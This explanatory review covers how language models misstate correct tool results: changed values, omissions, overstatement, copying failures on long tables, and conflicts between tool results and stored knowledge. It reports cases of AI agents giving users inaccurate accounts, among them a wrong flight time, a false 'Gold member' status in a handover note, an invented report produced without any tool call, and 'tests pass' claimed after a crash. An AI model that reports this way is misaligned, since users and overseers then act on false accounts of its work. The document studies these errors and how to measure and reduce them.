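# Errors introduced when language models restate verified tool outputs to users

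## From tool result to answer: the step and its errors

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what should come next from the text it already has. Many such models also use tools, which are other programs, such as databases, search engines or calculators, that fetch or compute what the model cannot get from its training. When a manager asks such a system how many orders came in last quarter, a database counts the orders and the model then writes a sentence or a table reporting the result. That sentence or table is a restatement of the tool result. A restatement error occurs when the answer differs from a correct tool result in a way that would mislead the user.

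These errors are easy to overlook because they occur in the last step, after a correct query to a correct database. The reader often sees only a fluent sentence with a figure in it, not the query or the database.

### How a result reaches the answer

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the process into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's question, together with a list of tools it may use.
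2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool with those arguments.
4. The application sends the output back to the model in a second request.
5. The model writes the final answer, or asks for more tool calls.

The model runs nothing itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* says of the Claude models. It emits a request, and other software runs the tool. In OpenAI's example, the user asks about the weather in Paris, a weather tool returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C, and the model writes that it is 25C in Paris today. The model generated the 25 in that sentence itself, without a program copying it from the tool result.

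Step 4 matters most here because it turns the result into text. OpenAI lets developers choose the format and adds, "The model will interpret that string as needed." The result then becomes part of the model's input, along with the question, the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation.

Two common designs work this way. In text-to-SQL, the tool is a database. The model translates the user's question into SQL, the standard query language for relational databases, the database returns rows, and the model turns the rows into an answer. The model can misstate those rows even when its query was correct. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step selects passages that seem relevant, software adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Some RAG systems search before the model writes anything, so there is no tool call, but the last step is the same.

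### Why a correct result does not guarantee a correct answer

A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, from its whole input and from what it has written so far, and the surrounding software picks one. If the input contains the figure 184,250, then "184" is probably by far the likeliest way to begin that figure in the answer. It is not the only way. "148" keeps some small probability, and so does the figure from the next row, or a number that the model's training makes plausible. Once "148" is on the page, the next step takes it as given and ",250" follows quite naturally. (How a figure splits into tokens varies from model to model.)

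The more values a model has to retype, the more likely its answer is to contain an error. Suppose a model gets each value right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. An answer with 6 values is then entirely right 99.4% of the time, and an answer with 600 values about 55% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these percentages only illustrate the trend. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), a study of a deployed travel assistant, makes the same point about designs in which the model writes out the search results again on each turn, because every field of every row can go wrong each time. The assistant in the study avoids this by sending records straight to the user's screen without passing them through the model.

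Developers can enforce an output format through constrained decoding, in which software sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the format. A price field, for example, can be made to hold a number. The tianpan.co blog post *Structured Output Is Not Validated Output* (2026) explains that a format can require a number and a currency code, but doesn't contain the facts that this product costs 49.99 and that the customer paid in euros. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's manual for its own version of the technique, also warns that outputs "can still contain mistakes". Ordinary generation doesn't guarantee even the format, and neither method compares the answer with the tool result.

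In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found real cases in transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents with access to a company's records. In one case, the flight tool returned a departure time of 23:00, but the agent, the 2025 model Kimi-K2-Thinking, told the customer 5:00 PM. It repeated the wrong time in the summary before the booking change, and the customer consented. The benchmark gave full marks because it checked which flights ended up in the database, and those were correct. Cao and colleagues report that the model had converted the time correctly in its reasoning before giving the customer the wrong hour.

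### One result and five ways to get it wrong

Take a shop with four sales regions. Its manager asks for paid orders by region in the third quarter of 2026. The model writes a correct query, which selects the paid orders from July to September, counts them and adds up their value for each region. The tool returns three rows and a note:

| Region | Paid orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| North | 412 | €184,250 |
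| South | 398 | €171,900 |
| West | 61 | €30,480 |

*Note: East not yet loaded*

A faithful answer would read, "In the third quarter of 2026 the North had 412 paid orders worth €184,250, the South 398 worth €171,900 and the West 61 worth €30,480. The East is not in the database yet." The faulty answers below start from the same correct result.

| Error type | Faulty answer | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
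| Changed value | "The North's 412 paid orders came to €148,250." | Two digits have swapped places. €36,000 is missing, and the South now seems to lead. |
| Omission | All three rows, correct, with no word about the East | The manager takes three regions for the whole business. |
| Wrong binding | "The North had 412 customers." | The 412 are orders, and one customer can place several. |
| Addition | "The North came first with €184,250, thanks to the autumn campaign." | The result contains nothing about a campaign or about causes. |
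| Overstatement | "Paid orders in all regions came to €386,630." | The sum is right for three regions, and there are four. |

Binding is what a value refers to: its entity, quantity, period, unit and scope. "412 customers" gets the digits right and the quantity wrong.

The omission and the overstatement both involve the note on the East, but they need different checks. "All regions" is a false claim that anyone can catch by comparing it with the note. The answer that only leaves out the East contains no false claim, so a checker that goes through it statement by statement will find support for each one and pass it. To catch an omission, the checker has to start from the tool result and work out what the user needed from it.

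Published classifications divide these errors somewhat differently. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting such errors, lists contradiction of the input, baseless information and omission, which correspond closely to changed values, additions and omissions. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for voice agents, puts wrong values, omitted caveats and faulty arithmetic into one class of misrepresented tool results, and statements with no source into another class. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that read company filings, grades the digits of each figure separately from its binding. It treats scope as part of binding, so "all regions" would count as a wrong binding too. Overstatement still seems worth naming separately, because it also covers claims without figures, such as "the tests pass" after a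 test program has crashed. That example comes from *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of how agents report failed tool calls.

### When a change is legitimate

An answer that changed nothing would just copy the tool's table, and users often want something shorter. A change counts as an error only if it would mislead them.

Rounding is usually harmless. Zhu and colleagues accept a figure if its digits match the source at the precision the answer uses. By that rule, an answer can restate €184,250 as "about €184,000" but not as "about €190,000". *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of checklists for judge models (language models that grade other models' answers), includes a stricter checklist for conversation summaries, which requires every number exactly as given. Strictness has some merit, since even correct rounding can mislead. Rounded to the nearest hundred thousand,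 the figures for the North and the South are both €200,000, so a manager who asked which did better can't tell from the answer.

The same checklist gives a workable test for selection, which is whether the answer leaves out anything whose absence makes one of its statements misleading. If the manager asks only about the South, "398 paid orders, worth €171,900" is complete without the other rows or the note. If the manager asks which region sold most, the answer can leave out the West but still needs the note, because the North leads only among the three loaded regions and the East might turn out to be larger.

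A paraphrase is acceptable if it keeps the meaning in context. The model can write "412 purchases that customers have paid for" but not "412 customers". Whether "412 sales" is acceptable depends on the company, since some firms record a sale when the goods ship. The model can also calculate a number from the result, if the arithmetic is right and the label fits. For example, "871 paid orders in the three regions loaded so far" is a good answer, even though 871 is not in the table.

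Some cases are a matter of degree. Bogavelli and colleagues have their judge model rate each kind of failure from 3 (no issue) to 1 (clear violation with material impact). A small embellishment that changes no decision gets a 2, which still passes, while a misstated fee or balance that the customer could act on gets a 1. This rule probably matches what users care about, but the judge has to predict what the user will do with the answer.

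### Faithful and true

An answer is faithful if the tool result supports it, whether or not the tool result is true. Suppose a clerk entered a €9,000 refund against the South instead of the North. The North's real total is €175,250 and the South's is €180,900, so the South was ahead. The answer that gives the North €184,250 is still faithful, but it is false, and more care in the writing step could not have corrected it.

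An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The sentence about the autumn campaign could be another example. The campaign may have brought in orders, although it had little time to do so before the quarter ended on 30 September. Even if it did, the sentence would mislead the manager, who would think the sales data had shown this.

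The distinction is useful in practice because checking truth and checking faithfulness require different evidence. As Bang and colleagues point out, a test of truth needs an authority outside the system, and people may dispute which authority to trust. Faithfulness can be tested with only the answer and the material the model received, both of which the software around the model can keep.

A good answer needs more than faithfulness to the tool result, however. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted errors in tool results and measured how often agents repeated them in their answers. Some agents questioned the result and even mentioned the correct value before answering, but still gave the user the planted value without a warning. An answer that reported the tool's result and mentioned the doubt would also be faithful, and far more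 useful.

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for output that contradicts, ignores or fabricates information relative to the supplied context, while Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes a separate use of "faithfulness", for whether a model's written reasoning reflects the process that led to its answer.

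### Errors that start earlier

Many wrong answers from tool-using models are not restatement errors, because the model had no correct result to restate. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), distinguishes errors in selecting a tool from errors in calling it, such as wrong, missing or invented arguments. In the shop, the model might query the table of website visits or forget to restrict the query to paid orders. The database would then return accurate figures for the wrong question, and the model might report them unchanged.

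An agent can also skip the tool altogether. *AgentAbstain* (2026) records a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls and invented a complete report, with 1,200 units of bottled water, 450 medical kits and a submission number that did not exist. (Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied inventions of this sort when no suitable tool is available.)

A less obvious source of error is the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text the model reads. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gives instructions for auditing such code, including checks for output that hides how much the tool searched or whether it cut a list short. If the shop's formatter dropped the note on the East, the model could not pass it on. The three-region answer would then be faithful to everything the model had received, but the manager would still not learn what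 the note said.

Another transcript from Cao and colleagues does show an error in the last step. An airline customer insisted that she was a Gold member. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, looked her up, and the tool returned "regular". The model then wrote "Gold member" in its handover note to a human colleague, who might well have granted her compensation because of it. Cao and colleagues call this a synthesis failure, as opposed to a retrieval failure.

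That diagnosis is straightforward with a full transcript but harder across thousands of runs, and researchers handle it in different ways. *Failure-Transparent Agents* keeps the record of a failed tool call constant and varies only how the model responds, so differences in the final reports cannot come from tool choice or retries. Zhu and colleagues let their agents run through four stages (retrieve, extract, calculate, synthesize) and log the first stage whose output departs from the reference answer. They also found that the search step often missed passages the agents needed, which accounts for part of the errors on one type of filing. Counting wrong figures from complete runs will therefore tend to overstate how many arose when the model wrote its answer.

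## Changed values and missing rows

The simplest way to study the last step by itself is to give a model a correct result and ask only for a written copy. Hoang (2026), in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, did this with a travel assistant that a company runs for real customers. Hoang froze real flight data from SerpAPI and Seats.aero so the correct values could not change between runs. For each of 50 queries, the model received the list of flights and a fixed instruction on how to present it, but not the traveller's question, so it had nothing to interpret or filter.

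Hoang compared four ways of showing the flights to the user. In three of them, the model wrote out the list as a Markdown table (plain text with marks for rows and columns), as JSON (a notation of labelled fields that programs can read), or as JSON under an enforced format. In the fourth, software sent the records directly to the screen. The three model-written versions had a mean field fidelity, the share of the source's values that the answer reproduces, of 0.87 to 0.89, so 11–13% of cells counted as wrong. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and none triggered an error message. Enforcing the format made no difference to the average.

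On the largest results, answers in the two looser formats lost rows without warning or broke off when the connection sending them reached its limit. Answers in the enforced format got through but took 1.5 times as long.

### Copying by position and copying by context

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Copying Under Repetition* that between 2015 and 2017 several groups built explicit copy mechanisms into text-writing networks, so that a network could point to a word in its input. Today's models mostly learn to copy from training alone. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to reproduce strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters, with 50 strings for each length and type. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but when a string contained long runs of one letter, averaging about 100 letters each, they sometimes stopped early or wrote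 far too many.

Wrong figures and codes are probably not caused mainly by the way they split into tokens. The resulting tokens have no meaning of their own, and each could be a fresh chance of error, but random letters also split into meaningless pieces and the models copied them well. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built strings from symbols that each model reads as a single token, so no symbol could be split. The five models they tested in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still failed on a substantial share of the strings, and did worse as the strings grew longer. Splitting may still add to the difficulty. For example, one OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 identical four-letter tokens, so the model has to keep track of blocks instead of letters.

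Wen and colleagues have a better explanation. A model could copy by position, finding the 40th item in the source to write the 40th item in the answer. It could also copy by context, searching the source for the last few tokens it wrote and then writing whatever followed them there. Copying by context works well on random text, because a short sequence of tokens rarely occurs twice. In a repetitive source, the same sequence occurs in many places, and the model can't tell from the sequence alone which one to continue from.

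They conjecture that models use a mixture of the two methods. To test this, they built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipping some of the symbols at random. Accuracy fell as more of the blocks stayed intact, even though the length was constant. They also trained a small model and examined its attention, the weights it places on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. In a failed copy, the final layer put weight on the correct token but also on wrong tokens nearby, spaced at regular intervals. A large commercial model may work differently, but its errors are consistent with the same explanation.

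Guo and colleagues proved that, in a simplified class of models with limited numerical precision, adding another copy of a token to a long enough run of it doesn't change the next prediction, so the model can't both finish the run and stop in the right place. The proof doesn't cover the designs most current models use, but small models of those designs also failed on long runs in the same experiments.

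These strings are more repetitive than most tool results. In a test closer to real use, Wen and colleagues had five models turn 200 to 500 measurements into a list for a Python program, and all five made errors here too. But the measurements repeated every 2 to 10 values, which is rare in sales tables.

Real results contain milder repetition. One flight search in Hoang's follow-up study, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, returned 48 flights with only seven different prices in points, and 27 of the flights cost 7,500. After writing that price, the model could continue from any of 27 places in the source. In an example from *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), the same labels for the arrival airport and its code appear before both ARN (Stockholm), where the journey ends, and HEL (Helsinki), where the first leg ends, so either code would look right in an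 answer.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, also blame similar rows and columns for the errors they counted in responses to questions about tables. In one response, the model mistook an entry in the "Organization" column for an award. In another, it went through a list of dates and skipped only 23 October. Depending on the model, between 5.7% and 46.5% of responses to their main set of questions cited a table value wrongly or left out a needed one.

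The models behind those percentages were small or mid-sized, and the counts include slips in their written reasoning, many of which did not affect the final answer. The judge model that counted the errors was right 92.7% of the time in a manual check, so the lowest rate is smaller than the judge's own error rate. When Yang and colleagues told one model, Qwen3-8B, not to omit or miscite anything, its rate fell only from 14.0% to 12.5%. The same model made such errors in 18.5% of its texts for ToTTo, a 2020 benchmark for describing tables in words. Newer and larger models do much better when the answer needs only a few figures, and Zhu and colleagues found that models of late 2026 seldom miscopy numbers from company filings.

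### Long results and answers that stop early

Hoang's follow-up study measured the effect of length directly. For each of six routes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, received the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the search results and was asked for afternoon departures only. An answer counted as correct if it had the right number of rows and every value matched. Each percentage in the middle column comes from 18 runs.

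| Rows the model received | Fully correct answers | Expected at a constant risk per row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 72% | 69% |
| 25 | 44% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 6% | 3% |

The right-hand column is a calculation added for comparison. It assumes that each row has an independent 3.6% chance of spoiling the answer, the rate that fits the five-row result. The calculation matches the results well up to 25 rows, so the number of rows alone could explain the extra failures. At 50 rows, more than twice as many answers were correct as the calculation predicts. That would make sense if errors cluster in some answers, though with so few runs it could partly be luck.

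The test mixes copying with selection, because the model had to pick out the afternoon flights as well as write them down. Most of the failures were wrong sets of rows. Hoang examined 99 failed answers from a related experiment, and in 96 of them the rows were real and their values almost all correct. In one conversation, a request for flights with at least two free seats should have produced 74 rows, but the model wrote 55. The next request was for the afternoon flights among them. There were 11, but the model worked from its own faulty list and returned 45.

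Changed values were rarer. In 25 of 943 tables, the model corrupted an identifier inside an otherwise real row, such as writing flight BR68 for BR62. Most of these tables came from runs with long results. In one run, the model garbled 24 of the 103 rows it wrote. Often it had dropped or recombined the connecting flights of an itinerary, which looks more like mixing up similar rows than trouble with digits.

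Output limits explain some missing rows, but probably not most of these. A model can write only so many tokens in one answer, and an answer that reaches the limit breaks off wherever it happens to be. Hoang set no limit beyond the providers' defaults, and Flash's shortened tables were correctly formatted to the end, so the model seems to have closed them itself. Limits did matter for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. In four runs, the tables it kept rewriting filled its entire context window, the 128,000 tokens it can take in at once. (Software can also shorten a tool result before the model receives it, a practice that *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes.)

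Hoang ran the same test on four models, using one route with 198 flights and six runs per size. The models failed at different lengths and in different ways.

| Model | Table size at which accuracy collapsed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Under 10 rows | Broken fields or unreadable JSON |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10–25 rows | A correct count of the flights, with no table |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50–100 rows | Real rows, but the wrong set |
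| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No sudden collapse; 50% correct at 198 rows | A few rows missing, such as 74 written out of 77 |

Claude Haiku's failure is perhaps the easiest to notice, because a user who sees "Found 48 award flights" above an empty space knows something is missing. Flash's failure is harder to notice because a table of 55 real flights looks complete.

None of these four is a leading model in late 2026, and the pattern suggests that stronger models can handle longer tables. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of its longest answers wrong, so the pattern doesn't suggest that the problem disappears. To check whether long conversations caused the errors, Hoang also placed large and small tables at different points in the same dialogue. Table size had a strong effect, but position had no detectable effect.

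### Tidied names and times

Some changes look more like editing than slips. Models learn from a great deal of text written for people, where writers convert minutes to hours and minutes and shorten long names. Hoang's first study lists abbreviated names among the corrupted values. In the follow-up, GPT-4o-mini wrote "21h 55m" in a field that required a whole number. A program would probably reject that value, though a person could read it easily.

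How many of these changes count as errors depends on the scoring. The follow-up converts values to a common form before comparing them. Hoang corrected the conversion of times partway through the study, because the scoring had been penalising model-written tables for their timestamp format. Some of the 11–13% in the first study may therefore be harmless changes in format. Other changes can matter to the user. "London" is a reasonable short form of "London Gatwick", but a traveller choosing a train to the airport needs the full name.

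Tidying by the model is the least tested of the possible causes. The copying experiments provide little evidence about it because they use strings of a's and b's, which give the model nothing to tidy.

### What an average of 88% means

An answer that gives five details for each of two flights has ten cells. If each cell has a 12% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.88^10, or about 28%, so about 72% of such answers would contain at least one error.

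That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because errors tend to occur together. In the first study, an answer with the wrong number of rows scores zero, however many of its values are right, because a traveller can't book a flight that isn't shown. The follow-up uses the same rule. If the rule applied to the published averages, as it seems to have done, a mean of 0.88 over 50 answers could come from 44 perfect answers and 6 with missing rows. Then 88% of the answers would be fully correct, not 28%.

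Errors can cluster for several reasons. An answer that stops early omits many values at once. For example, one that ends after 55 of 74 rows loses 19 flights, each with up to 15 scored fields. Yang and colleagues found that a model that has misquoted a table often repeats its own wrong value later in the same answer instead of going back to the source. This also happens across a conversation when the model reuses its earlier tables. In the follow-up's main experiment, a set of 24 longer dialogues, Flash failed 72% of the time after a faulty answer and 31% after a correct one.

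Errors in the same experiment must have been concentrated in about half of the answers, rather than occurring independently. On average, 82.7% of the values that Hoang could compare were right. If errors were independent at that rate, an answer with ten values would be entirely correct only 15% of the time. Yet 45.7% of answers were entirely correct, and many of them had far more than ten values.

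The 82.7% also doesn't reflect missing rows, because it compares only flights that appear in both the answer and the correct table. So the answer that listed only 55 of the 74 flights scored 100%.

An average over tables of different lengths also hides how much accuracy varies with length. In the afternoon-departures test, 49% of Flash's answers were fully correct across the five table sizes, but the model got 15 of 18 right for tables of 5 flights and 1 of 18 for tables of 100. A traveller who read only the average would not know how accurate the model is for searches the size of theirs.

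## When stored knowledge overrides the result

When stored knowledge overrides a tool's result, the wrong value is more predictable than in a copying error, which can substitute almost anything nearby in the source. The model tends to give a value that its training made likely. Suppose a company's shares cost about $180 when a model's developers gathered its training data, and the company has since split each share into four. The model calls the right price tool, which returns $46, but tells the user that a share costs about $180. A user who half remembers the old price probably won't question that figure.

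Researchers call a clash between a model's stored knowledge and a tool's output a knowledge conflict. It can only happen when training has already made the model likely to produce a particular value, so it is probably rare for private data, such as a shop's quarterly orders, and more common for share prices, officeholders or drug doses.

### Two values competing for one place

When a model restates a figure from a tool, the returned value and the value from its stored knowledge are both plausible next tokens. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied the simplest form of this competition by giving 31 open models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the capital of Poland. A model could answer London, from the prompt, or Warsaw, from its stored knowledge.

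Larger models gave the stored answer more often, partly because the smallest had never learned some of the facts. Facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Wording could matter more than either factor. Rephrasing the question alone changed one model's rate of stored answers by 95 percentage points. An experiment with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how hard a model's stored knowledge is to override.

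Fouilhé and colleagues measured which of the two answers ranked higher at each of the model's successive processing layers. The answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Earlier researchers had looked for distinct parts responsible for each answer among the attention heads, the units in each layer that draw information from earlier tokens. They described some as "memory heads" and others as "context heads".

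Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that attention heads don't have such fixed roles. In Gemma-2b, a small Google model, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the model's use of the prompt when it contained one false sentence. When the prompt contained a whole persuasive paragraph, removing two of those four had the opposite effect. Removing more heads didn't always work better either. Removing the three best heads for restoring the stored answer raised its probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Developers therefore can't simply remove a fixed set of heads to stop a model from using stored knowledge.

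### How often models ignore a returned value

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests conflicts between stored knowledge and tool results with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each task, a simulated tool returns a value that contradicts a plausible expectation. Another 250 control tasks offer the same tools but don't require them.

Each task runs in two steps. First, the model decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the software supplies the prepared value, blocks further calls and prompts the model for its final answer. This distinguishes models that never requested the value from models that received it and wrote something else.

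A rule-based program and two judge models then label each run by majority vote. For the 750 tasks that need a tool, the possible labels are clean use, a skipped call, an ignored result and fabrication, where the model invents details, such as a date or status, that the tool didn't return. The main score is the share of clean runs. xAI's Grok-4.3 scored highest of the 19 models, with 86.33%.

Grok-4.3 failed in about 14% of the tasks, mostly by skipping the tool call. It made no call in 11.80% of the tasks, ignored the result in 1.74% and fabricated details in 0.13%. The errors after a call total 1.87% of all tasks, or about 2.1% of the 88.20% in which the model made a call. The last column below gives this rate for other models in the benchmark.

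| Model | Headline score | No tool call | Errors among tasks with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 40.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini have almost the same headline score, but GPT-5.4 Mini made errors after a tool call nearly eight times as often. Apart from the two Llama models, which date from 2024, every model had an error rate after a call between 1.0% and 8.7%. The Llama models also called tools in most of the control tasks, so a model that readily calls tools may still not use what they return.

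Small differences in the last column mean little, because the labels are uncertain. Soni measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 between the two judge models, about 0.65 between either judge and the rule-based program, and 0.69 for all three together. For ignored results alone, it was 0.53. The raters still agreed on that label 86% of the time, but 14% disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 2%.

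The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. Without the two Llama models, the median was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have stronger expectations about share prices, price-to-earnings ratios and market values. That seems plausible, but both rates come from the rule-based program alone, which can reject a correct answer because of its wording. A market value can be written in many ways, and the three raters agreed least on finance, so some of the 12.24% may be correct answers.

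The benchmark shows that a model replaced the returned value, but Soni doesn't claim to know whether the replacement came from training or was made up. The tasks are also designed to provoke conflicts between returned values and the model's stored knowledge. This kind of error can't occur when the two match, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

### When the tool is the one that is wrong

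Soni's benchmark treats the returned value as correct. But real tools can return outdated information or look up the wrong person, and in those cases a model helps the user by giving its stored answer instead.

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models each question twice, once allowing only stored knowledge and once only tools. They counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed, which happened in 14.1% of tasks for GPT-4o and 83.2% for a small Llama model adapted for tool use. These figures don't measure restatement error, because a mistyped calculation would count as a conflict even if the model reported the calculator's output perfectly.

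Cheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's tool-based answer conflicted with its stored answer, the tool-based answer was right about half the time, the stored answer about a fifth of the time, and neither in the rest. When they gave GPT-4o both answers and asked it to resolve the conflict, it chose wrongly in about 42% of cases, whether the tool-based or the stored answer was right. Warning models about misinformation barely helped, reducing GPT-4o's conflict rate from 14.1% to 13.8%.

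*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 542 factual questions with verified answers. Each model first answered without tools, then answered the same question again with a tool result that was either correct or a plausible mistake. This gives four cases: model and tool both right, only the model right, only the tool right, and both wrong.

In one example, a model correctly answered that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. After a tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different officer in the series, the same model gave that name instead.

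Four instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a correct tool in 86.0–93.1% of the cases where their own answer had been wrong. When the tool was wrong and their own answer had been correct, they kept their answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases. A model that always copied the tool would score 100%, 0% and 100% on these three measures, and the four models scored fairly close to this.

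The two benchmarks therefore score the same behaviour in opposite ways. A model that repeats a planted value passes Soni's test and fails the test with the *M\*A\*S\*H* question. Following the tool helps only when the tool is right, so a high score for doing so doesn't show that a model can tell a good result from a bad one.

Two annotators checked 120 answers that repeated a wrong tool result, and none of the answers mentioned a conflict. Varlamov and colleagues also ran one larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which kept its correct answers somewhat more often, but still only 21% of the time.

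They tested no leading commercial models, but *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) did, adding misleading notes, such as a false answer key or search snippet, to 1,000 questions. With the notes, GPT-5.5 got 10.5% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 12.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12.9%. These models look much harder to mislead, but many of the questions involve mathematics or reasoning, so a model can discover that the note is wrong by working out the answer again, which it can't do for a fact such as which actor played a part.

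### Training a model to choose between sources

Whether a model should defer less to its tools depends on how reliable they are. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool alone is right in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of cases, and the model alone in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the tool about 92% of the time. With a tool this reliable, a method that makes the model defer less must rarely make it reject correct results.

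Varlamov and colleagues tried to teach models to discriminate. Half of their training examples contained a correct tool result to follow and half a wrong one to reject. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on the desired answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested each model only on questions kept out of its training. The changes from supervised fine-tuning, in percentage points, were:

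| Model | Keeping a correct answer against a wrong tool | Following a correct tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3 | No detected change |
| Gemma-2-9B | +17.0 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No improvement | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +41.8 | −27.6 |

Llama and Gemma became better at choosing between the tool's output and their stored knowledge, but Mistral mostly became more likely to reject the tool's output. On these figures, Mistral's training improves overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than about 40% of the cases where only one source is right, since 27.6 ÷ (27.6 + 41.8) is 0.40. For most databases, the training would therefore do more harm than good. DPO produced smaller changes, but it also succeeded with Llama and Gemma and failed with Mistral.

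Prompts had similar trade-offs. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that tool outputs may be wrong or outdated raised the share of its correct answers that it kept by 13 points, but it followed correct tools 7 points less often. It also became far less likely to withhold an answer when the tool reported an error. Across all the prompts and training methods, 19 of 20 combinations made a model less likely to withhold an answer after a tool error or on an unanswerable question.

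When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B only on examples with misleading notes, it resisted such notes better, but its accuracy with correct notes fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. Training on an equal mixture of misleading, correct, irrelevant and absent notes instead raised that accuracy slightly, to 80.0%. Context can also lack the answer, and *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a reward that accounts for this. If the supplied text contains the answer, the model earns the most for answering correctly and the least for declining. If the text lacks the answer, the model earns the reward by declining.

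### Strengthening the input as the model writes

Other methods leave the training alone and change how the software picks each token. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the supplied text and compares the probabilities. If *p* is a token's probability with the text and *r* its probability without it, the method gives the token a weight of

*p* × (*p* / *r*)^α

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength.

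For the share price, suppose the model gives $180 a probability of 0.9 without the tool result and 0.6 with it. The probability of $46 is then 0.1 without the result and 0.4 with it, so ordinary generation would favour $180. With α = 1, the weight of $46 is 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6 and the weight of $180 is 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4, which raises the probability of $46 from 40% to 80%.

The same calculation would promote $46 if the tool had returned it by mistake. Later versions, including *CoCoA* (2025), adjust the strength at each token according to signs of conflict between the supplied text and the model's stored knowledge. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that four of these methods have the same mathematical form and mostly push towards the supplied text. When the text was wrong and the model's stored answer was right, existing methods gave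 the right answer less than 6% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues proposed strengthening the text's influence only when the model is more certain with the text than without it, and otherwise blending the two sets of probabilities. This raised the 6% to between 16% and 33%, without worse results when the text was right, but the model still followed most wrong texts. They also showed mathematically that strengthening the text's influence too much can make an answer run on or stop early, because it affects whether the model adds another token or ends the answer. That would be a problem for long tables, which models already cut short.

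Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, collected questions on which models with 8 or 9 billion parameters had kept their stored answer despite a passage that contradicted it. Prompting corrected between 7.5% and 22.8% of these answers, and context-aware decoding between 8.2% and 17.0%. Amplifying selected patterns of internal activity worked much better, and in Gemma-2-9B eight patterns were enough. Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, the low figures for prompting don't apply to ordinary use.

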